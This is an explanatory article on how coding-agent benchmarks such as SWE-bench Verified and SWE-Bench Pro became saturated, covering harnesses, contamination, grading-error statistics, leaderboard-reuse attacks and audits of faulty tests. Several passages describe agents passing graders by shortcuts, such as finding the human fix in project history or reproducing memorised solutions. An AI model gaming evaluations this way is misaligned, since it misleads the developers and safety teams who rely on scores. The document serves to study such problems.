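# Keeping coding-agent benchmarks hard: saturation, private task sets and security testing

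## How coding agents are tested, and what happened to the scores

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it marks the task finished. Developers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of software tasks with a program that grades each result. The main score is the pass rate, the share of tasks whose tests the agent's solution passes, on one attempt unless stated otherwise. In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench, on which the best-known later benchmarks are based. By April 2026 a model had solved 93.9% of a screened subset of it. OpenAI had helped build that subset and recommended a harder successor, but by July 2026 it no longer supported either.

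A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It supplies tools, instructions and limits, runs the model's commands and returns the output. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research institute that runs its own tests of new models, describes a simple harness. The model has a command line and tools for editing files. On each turn it takes one action, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it has left. After 2 million fresh tokens, or 20 million re-read from a cache, it must submit its work as it stands, though in practice only models stuck in a loop reach that limit. Epoch AI also cuts the network connection and deletes the project's history after the bug report, because that history contains the human fix. An agent that found and used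 the fix would be taking a shortcut, which means passing the grader without doing the task as intended.

The choice of harness can change a model's score a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 38.3% with a bare command line and 50.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The developer's setup doesn't always produce the higher score, though. Claude Opus 4.6 got 56.7% in the bare harness, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. Because a score reflects both the model and the harness, a lead of three or four points between two companies' figures may be due to tooling.

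### One task, from bug report to verdict

A repository is a project's code together with the record of every change to it. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects' repositories, users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose changes as "pull requests". Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used these records to build the benchmark *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

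One of them has the name django__django-11099, which combines the repository with the number of the pull request. Django is a framework for building websites in Python, and it includes a check on which usernames a site will accept. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported a hole in that check. Two validators, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any script, compare the username with this pattern:

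`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the name, the part in brackets allows letters, digits, underscores and four punctuation signs, and the `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username such as "joe" followed by a newline gets through. Grosse suggested using `\A` and `\Z` instead, since `\Z` matches only at the very end.

The agent receives the report and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. Finding the code to change can be much of the work, because the average codebase in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. In this example, the report includes the module's name, so the search is short. The agent edits the code, perhaps tries out a few usernames, and signals that it is finished. Its output is a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

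The benchmark also stores a reference solution (often called the gold patch), the human-written change that it treats as correct. For this task, the reference solution only replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines. That is small even for SWE-bench, where the average reference solution touches about 33 lines. Grosse had also proposed replacing `^` with `\A`, but a Django contributor checked that the two behave the same under these settings and left `^` alone. An agent that followed Grosse's proposal exactly would write a different patch but should still pass, because the grader runs the code and doesn't compare it with the reference solution.

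The grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is applied, so they show whether the agent fixed the bug. Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the reference solution is applied, so they show whether the agent broke something else. SWE-bench runs a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

Django's own test file illustrates both. For Django 4.2, Debian's *test_validators.py* (Debian is a Linux distribution that republishes the source of its packages) lists usernames that each validator must reject, including one that ends in a newline. Debian's copy for the older Django 1.11 has no such entry. The newer test fails on the faulty pattern because the validator doesn't raise the expected error, and it passes once the pattern uses `\Z`. The same tests include names that the validators must still accept,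 such as "jean-marc" and, for the any-script validator, "René", so an agent can't pass by rejecting every username. The file also has tests of the password rules, including one that requires Django to reject "godzilla" as too common. A fix to usernames shouldn't change how those rules work, and regression tests check for that kind of side effect.

Each patch is graded pass or fail, and it passes only if every test in both groups passes. With tests like these, a patch that repairs one validator but not the other fails. No person reads the patch, so grading hundreds of tasks takes little effort, but the tests alone determine what counts as correct. A false pass is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct solution that it rejects.

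### Hidden tests do not make a task private

The agent doesn't see the tests that will grade it, which are called hidden tests. Hiding them stops the agent from writing code to fit them while it works, but doesn't keep the task secret. OpenAI offers the Verified tasks for download, and Grosse's report, the fix and Django's tests were all on public websites before the benchmark existed.

If a model's training data includes those pages, it contains both the question and the answer. Exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training is called contamination. In the post that launched Verified, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably been exposed to the tasks. The username task was one example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows Google's Gemini 3 Flash writing out the two-line fix when prompted with only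 the task's ID.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination in 2023 and found little. They compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones, expecting that a model that had memorised fixes would do better on the older tasks. Given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. GPT-4 was the exception, solving 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but they ran it on only a quarter of the tasks. With scores this low, the comparison couldn't have shown much either way. They also planned to renew the benchmark by using the same pipeline to turn new issues into tasks, but the scores companies later quoted came from fixed sets.

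A private task set is stricter because its maintainer never publishes the tasks and is the only one who can run them. SWE-Bench Pro uses both private and public repositories, but the scores in the next few paragraphs are for its public split, which anyone can download.

Contamination is also different from saturation, though the two often occur together. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the highest attainable that it no longer separates stronger agents from weaker ones. That could happen without contamination, simply because agents got good at the tasks. The highest attainable score can be below 100%, since a faulty test may reject every honest solution.

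### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The top score in the first SWE-bench results, in October 2023, was 1.96%, or about 45 of the 2,294 tasks. It came from Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model. Claude 2 wasn't working as an agent, because a keyword search chose files that looked relevant to the issue and the model had to write its patch in one attempt, without running anything. At one of the limits Jimenez and colleagues set on how much text the model was given, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. But even with exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the tasks.

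Agents that could explore the codebase themselves did much better. By 5 August 2024 the best of them solved 20% of the full SWE-bench set. On 13 August OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these tasks in its best harness, compared with 16% of the full set.

Part of that doubling came from an easier mix of tasks. The screeners estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would each take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the Verified ones. OpenAI also found that scores rose within each band of difficulty, which fits its explanation that the screening had removed impossible tasks.

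Verified became the standard benchmark to report. The best score rose from 74.9% in about August 2025 to 80.9% six months later. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same, because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests and some of the solutions were in the models' training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

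Scores on Verified kept climbing anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, claims a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The model scored 93.9% on Verified, leaving only about 30 tasks unsolved, while Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% in February. This 13-point gain in two months, which would be remarkable on a sound test, is hard to interpret because OpenAI had just concluded that further gains increasingly measured how much of the benchmark a model had seen. The score alone doesn't separate that exposure from skill.

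Scores rose even faster on SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released as a harder test with longer tasks. Its public split has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on that split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On Verified, the rise from 33.2% to 80.9% had taken about a year and a half. In July 2026, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI retracted the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

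For now, models score well below the maximum on newer benchmarks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These are weighted marks for the quality of a code change, so they aren't comparable with pass rates.

### Who relies on the scores

Buyers look at benchmark scores, often at second hand. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, describes how SWE-bench Verified scores spread from launch posts to sales decks, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI tools. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, which found that they had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. The survey shows that buyers consider the scores, but not that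 the scores decide the purchase. Ganhotra worries that context gets lost as the scores spread. He imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around that score, unaware that the benchmark's own sponsor has abandoned it.

AI developers use benchmark scores to advertise their models. For about two years, OpenAI and Anthropic included SWE-bench Verified scores among the headline figures for new models. More recently, their launch posts have added scores on tests that nobody else can run. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't disclose what the tasks were or how it had vetted them.

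The third use is in safety decisions. As of August 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models, had a risk category for model autonomy. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the category's "Medium" level, and SWE-bench was one of several tests that OpenAI used to track it. This use was also a reason for creating Verified, because the faulty tasks in the original made models look less capable than they were. For a safety team, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can let a capability go unnoticed.

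The harness matters for the same reason. A model that seems harmless in a poor harness may do ten times better in a good one, as GPT-4 did on SWE-bench Lite, and anyone with access to the model can build a better harness after release. OpenAI concluded that it should run such tests continually, before, during and after training.

Coding scores kept this role after the first withdrawal. When OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it wrote that evaluation results inform its decisions on deployment and safety. It added that flawed results can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Outside the companies, CAIS had moved its public dashboard of AI progress from Verified to Pro as models neared the maximum score on the older test, partly to give discussions of AI safety better evidence.

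A saturated benchmark is little help for that purpose, even if every task in it is sound. A low score on a demanding test is some evidence that a model can't yet do a kind of work. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous level of skill has to find evidence elsewhere.

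## Statistics: what a nearly full scoreboard can show

A score near the maximum can have three causes. The agent may be able to do the tasks. The grader may make mistakes, which lowers the highest attainable score and pushes strong agents' scores together. Or developers may have tried many versions of an agent on the same test and kept the one that happened to do best. A pass rate alone can't separate these causes. That takes hand-checked solutions to measure grading error, task-by-task results to assess mastery, and new tasks of the same kind to test for the effect of selection.

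### Grading error

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, a the chance that the grader passes a wrong solution, and b the chance that it fails a right one. Right solutions make up p of the total, and the grader accepts 1 − b of them. Wrong solutions make up the remaining 1 − p, and a of those slip through. So:

observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader accepts a wrong solution with probability a = 0.08 and rejects a correct one with probability b = 0.24. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, measured rates close to these on 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A perfect agent then scores 76%, and an agent that solves nothing scores 8%. Each point of real improvement adds only 1 − a − b = 0.68 points to the score. An agent that halves its failures by raising its true solve rate from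 90% to 95% sees its score rise from 69.2% to 72.6%.

Solving the formula for the true solve rate gives p = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b). For the top score of 80.3% that OpenAI reported on SWE-Bench Pro, p comes out at 106%, which is impossible, so those error rates can't both hold for that model across the whole test. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and if a few bad tasks cause most of the false fails, the estimate of b could easily be off by 10 points. The same score would mean a true rate of 94% if b were 15%, or 88% if b were 10%.

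The rates may also differ between agents. A strict test may require a function name that isn't in the task description, and a model trained on the reference solution may use that name. That model would have a lower b than an equally skilled one that wasn't trained on the solution.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a pass rate s on n tasks, it is √(s(1 − s)/n). At a score of about 70% on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the standard error is 1.7 points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is about 2.4 points, because the two variances add.

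By the usual 95% standard, a gap must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. In the example, that threshold is 4.7 points and the gain is only 3.4. With a perfect grader, the agents would have scored 90% and 95%, and the 5-point gap would have been more than 3.5 times its standard error of 1.4 points. The faulty grader shrinks the gap and moves both scores towards the middle of the scale, where chance variation is greatest.

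The two agents take the same tasks, so it's better to compare them task by task than to treat them as having taken separate samples, as this calculation does. Each task scores +1 if only the first agent passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates the standard error of the gap by dividing the variance of these scores by the number of tasks and taking the square root. Suppose the two agents disagree on 89 of the 731 tasks, and the better one wins 57 of them. The gap is still 25 tasks, or 3.4 points, but its standard error falls to 1.3 points, which is small enough to tell the agents apart. The standard error falls because this method removes the luck that both agents share, such as an unusually hard set of tasks or a broken test that fails everyone.

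Other sources of error have the opposite effect. Tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 tasks from a dozen projects provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors that allow for such clusters and recommends that developers report them, along with the paired differences between models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

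Even paired comparison finds no significant differences between neighbouring entries at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-task results for all 134 public submissions as of 30 July 2026. The two leaders had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The paper compares each of the top thirty entries with the next one down using McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks that only one of the two agents solved are split between them more unevenly than would be likely by chance. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. Neighbours typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one task. On the full 2,294-task SWE-bench, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

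Entries far enough apart in the top thirty on Verified do differ significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks, and one version of their rule gives three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries. But they had only one run per submission, so they couldn't measure how much an agent's score varies between runs.

### Which tasks still separate agents

Designers of school exams have long faced the problem of questions that are too easy or too hard to rank the candidates. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one for difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference:

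P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and three units more raise it to 95%. Suppose two agents have abilities of 1 and 2. On a task of difficulty 1.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so a few dozen such tasks would probably show which is better. On a task of difficulty −4, their chances are 99.3% and 99.8%, and it would take about two thousand such tasks to tell them apart.

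A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the ranking. Its difficulty can't be estimated either, because any low enough value fits the data if all agents pass, and any high enough value fits if all fail. An agent's ability can't be estimated if it gets the same result on every task. AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench*, a page from a Stanford group that studies AI measurement, lists 22 such agents or models among the 192 tested on 89 command-line tasks, and the fitted model can't give them a finite ability. The lab marks the benchmark as saturated.

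By contrast, AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* marks Datacurve's benchmark as unsaturated. Its grid of 68 systems against 113 tasks contains 36,289 pass-or-fail results, or nearly five for each pairing. The lab fitted a Rasch model, with an added term for the test condition, to 80% of the grid and predicted the rest. Given one success and one failure from the held-out part, the model assigned the higher probability to the success 84.5% of the time. A single ability number per system therefore captures much of the pattern, though some systems do better or worse on particular tasks than that number predicts.

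Such a fit also shows how much room a benchmark has left. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, places 66 of its 250 tasks (uncertainty range 48 to 78) above the ability of the strongest agent tested, meaning the fitted model predicts that the agent would fail each of them more often than not. That count is a better guide than the pass rate to whether the benchmark will still be useful next year.

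Ranking agents by pass rate alone relies on an assumption about the tasks. AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, shows that among models where success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which the number of passes contains all the available information about ability. The Rasch model also requires that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one task does not help predict success on another. This may not hold for tasks that share a codebase. It also may not hold for an agent that is strong in Python and weak in Go, because no single ability value fits both languages.

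Misfit can help find faulty tasks. If stronger agents do worse on a task than weaker ones, its grader is worth checking. The chapter describes how Truong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to nine benchmarks, mostly outside coding. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. However, the method misses a test that rejects every solution, because strong and weak agents both fail it.

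Whether a task is informative also depends on which agents one compares. AIMS Lab's page for SWE-bench Verified marks that benchmark as unsaturated too, using results from 134 systems. Liu and colleagues also found that 94% of its tasks separated at least some of the 134 submissions, but the share collapsed as they narrowed the comparison to the leaders:

| Entries compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Tasks that separate them |
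|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

The human time estimates that came with Verified suggest that the split between the 285 tasks and the 51 mostly reflects difficulty. Annotators judged that 49% of the 285 would take under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51. Some of the 51 could still be faulty as well as hard, but not all of them are impossible to pass. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in all, so it must have passed at least about 20 of the 51, whether by skill or from memory.

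Deleting the uninformative tasks spreads the scores out but doesn't make the agents easier to tell apart statistically. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The paired test still could not separate any of the 29 pairs of neighbours, because it had already ignored the deleted tasks. With more tasks of the same kind, two agents that split 54 disputed tasks 28 to 26 would need a test about 52 times as large, or 26,000 tasks, for that difference to become significant. If new tasks made the disputes split 60 to 40, a test of about 900 tasks would be enough.

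### Choosing the winner on the same test

Suppose a team has 100 versions of an agent, with different prompts and settings, and each has a true pass rate of 70%. On 731 tasks, a version's score typically differs from 70% by 1.7 points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 74%. The team would announce that score, although the version is no better than the rest and nobody has looked at any of the tasks. Real versions of one agent pass and fail mostly the same tasks, which reduces this inflation. If any two versions disagree on 12% of tasks, the best score is still inflated by about 2.3 points on average, more than the gap between many adjacent leaderboard entries.

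Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction for teams that tune prompts or other settings. Its method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the examples, uses separate examples to choose a version and to score it, and averages over the splits.

Repeated feedback can distort scores more than choosing the best of several results once, because each score can guide the next attempt. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine-learning competitions with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each sheet kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With n hidden answers, the score rises above chance by an amount of order √(k/n). In the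 paper's simulation, the final sheet scored far better than chance on the 4,000 answers behind the leaderboard but stayed at about 50% on another 8,000.

Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, releases less information. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the published best can improve only about 100 times. The whole history of feedback can then be recorded in a short message, so it can't reveal much about the hidden answers. With a suitable margin, the published best differs from the true best by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2).

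The Ladder's error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the attack's √(k/n) by ten, but for n = 4,000 it raises the Ladder's bound by only about an eighth. On a small test, the guarantee is too loose to use. For 100 submissions to a 731-task benchmark, the paper's inequality shows at 95% confidence only that the published best score is within about 37 points of its true value. The Ladder did much better than its worst case on data from a real competition on the contest website Kaggle. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

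*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout for an analyst who has a training set and wants to check many ideas against a separate test set, the holdout. With its algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst learns only that the training and holdout results agree if they are close, and gets a value with random noise added if they differ. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

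More precisely, if B of m checks reveal overfitting, the holdout must grow roughly as √B · (ln m)^1.5. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) tightened this to √B · ln m, leaving out smaller factors. The constants are large. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method* (2019) found that the proof required an extremely large holdout even for ten checks, with one allowed to overfit and an error tolerance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

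### Has reuse inflated real scores?

Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less harm than the attacks suggest. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of that drop to differences between the old and new images and finds little sign of overfitting through reuse. An analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little severe overfitting. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

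*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows why that explanation may fail for language models. The benchmarks it studies report scores on several criteria, and users can weight them as they like, so many models can count as the best under some weighting. Each new winner reveals a little more about the test. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with log k, as it does for a single score. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test must grow with √k.

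Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed per-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task, an average of 95% of trials produced a false winner, meaning an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the figure was 49%. No attacker ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often normal development runs into the same problem.

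Coding benchmarks depart from the theory in several ways. The proofs assume that test items are drawn independently from one population, but SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 projects. They treat a submission as a fixed set of answers, but an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a developer can get a higher score by running it again. Many companies also compete on the same test, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. Finally, the guarantees concern the score as the grader calculates it, so if the grader rejects a quarter of correct solutions, the Ladder will preserve that error.

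Practice departs most from the theory's assumption that developers learn about the hidden answers only through the scores. SWE-bench's maintainers publish each leaderboard entry's result on every task, which made the audit by Liu and colleagues possible but reveals far more than the Ladder would. Developers can also download a public benchmark's tasks and reference solutions, and limiting the published scores doesn't protect against that.

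## Audits of tasks and their tests

When an agent fails a task, its score doesn't show whether the code or the test was at fault. To find out, somebody has to read the task, the tests and the patch. During 2026, companies, university groups and individual programmers did this for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and some newer benchmarks. All of them found faulty tasks, but the share they reported ranges from 14% in Verified to 66% in Pro, largely because they counted different faults.

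### Tests that ask for more than the task does

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had material flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the code that the description left open. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that weren't in the description. The other 5.1% had assorted problems. Each of the 138 tasks had already passed a review by three engineers when OpenAI put Verified together in 2024.

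The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, so that an argument declared as a string would appear as `a : String`. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. An agent that draws the right diagram with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check anything.

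The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other reported bugs in the function, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description includes only the first report. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

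The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole of Verified, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Faulty tasks collect among the failures. Two studies that covered all 500 tasks show how strongly:

| Audit of Verified | Tasks no agent solved | Tasks most agents solved | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 41.2% faulty | 5.7% | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 85% | 5% | 23% |

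In *PAIChecker*, a paper at the software-engineering conference ASE, Wang, Xu and He (2026) checked every task by hand for mismatches between the bug report and the pull request. For their study, the first column covers the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, and the second covers those that more than 100 had solved. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. For this study, the columns are based on the top 30 entries, and "most" means at least 90% of them. On tasks already classified as faulty or sound from human reviews and agents' results, the pair of models flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones.

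The two totals differ because the audits used different definitions. Of the 68 mismatches Wang and colleagues found, 30 were cases where the maintainers' own fix was incomplete or introduced new bugs, and only one was a test that required an exact message. Aggarwal and Hu flagged any test that accepted only one of several valid choices, including the wording of an error.

The same pattern appears in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard of proof, counting a test as faulty only if an agent could write an alternative fix that followed the description but failed the test when run. In their sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Language models still judged whether the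 alternative fix was reasonable. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the test conditions that the models had objected to, they both agreed on 33.

### Why scores passed the apparent ceiling

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. That seems to be the limit on honest scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks, so it passed at least 50 of the tasks that OpenAI had found faulty.

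Part of the explanation is that a faulty task isn't always impossible. OpenAI called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. An agent can pass a test that is too wide by doing more than the description asks. For example, an agent that thoroughly rewrote `nthroot_mod` for sympy-18199 might also fix the two bugs the description doesn't mention. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the unflagged ones.

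Agents may also guess what the tests require. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and the surrounding code often suggests a pattern to follow. Nearly all leading agents solved four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged, although the tests required unstated details such as the order of a list or the exact text of an error. The agents' patches differed, so they weren't all copying one remembered fix.

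The third possibility is that the model remembered details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning relied on Django's release notes for a parameter name that the description didn't give. An agent could also have found the fix in the project's history, if the harness left it there.

Scores can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details twice, first with only the bug report and then with the repository as well, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can supply a detail only with the repository has probably inferred it. If a model gives an arbitrary detail from the report alone, and models trained before the fix can't, it probably memorized the fix in training. A Django task from the paper would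 suit this experiment well. The task is only to stop a date field from crashing on enormous numbers, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0".

Repairing a task's description can also show whether an agent gets required details from outside it. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to faulty tasks and ran their small model again. On average, it solved each repaired task in 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. An agent that passes just as often without the added sentence must be getting the detail from somewhere else. Running the same comparison on a model that scores above 90% would show how many of its passes depend on details missing from the description.

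### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used more automation when it audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. A filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them tell real gaps in the description from ones that the project's conventions would fill. After several passes, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks.

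In parallel, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1% of all 731 tasks. OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the engineers' figure and the automated one. Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

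OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts lower scores by making correct solutions fail. The first two are OpenAI's new names for tests that are too narrow and too wide, respectively. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The fourth type, low-coverage tests, raises scores because the tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions pass.

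The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of category in 74% of cases. The two groups disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer who starts from failed attempts will tend to miss this flaw, because low-coverage tests can let incorrect solutions pass.

Here too, the best model scored higher than the number of broken tasks should allow. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves 72.6% of the benchmark, but the best model scored 80.3%. Low-coverage tests explain some of the excess, because an agent can easily pass them. Adding back every task with such tests raises the maximum expected score only to about 77%, so the model must have passed at least 26 broken tasks that it should have failed.

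The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described Pro's faults one day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. It reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude, in which lenient tests were the most common grading problem. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task has a test that only a wrong answer can pass. The task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose original code for "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". The maintainers later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the old test, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail. A reader who audited the whole set reported in the comments that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

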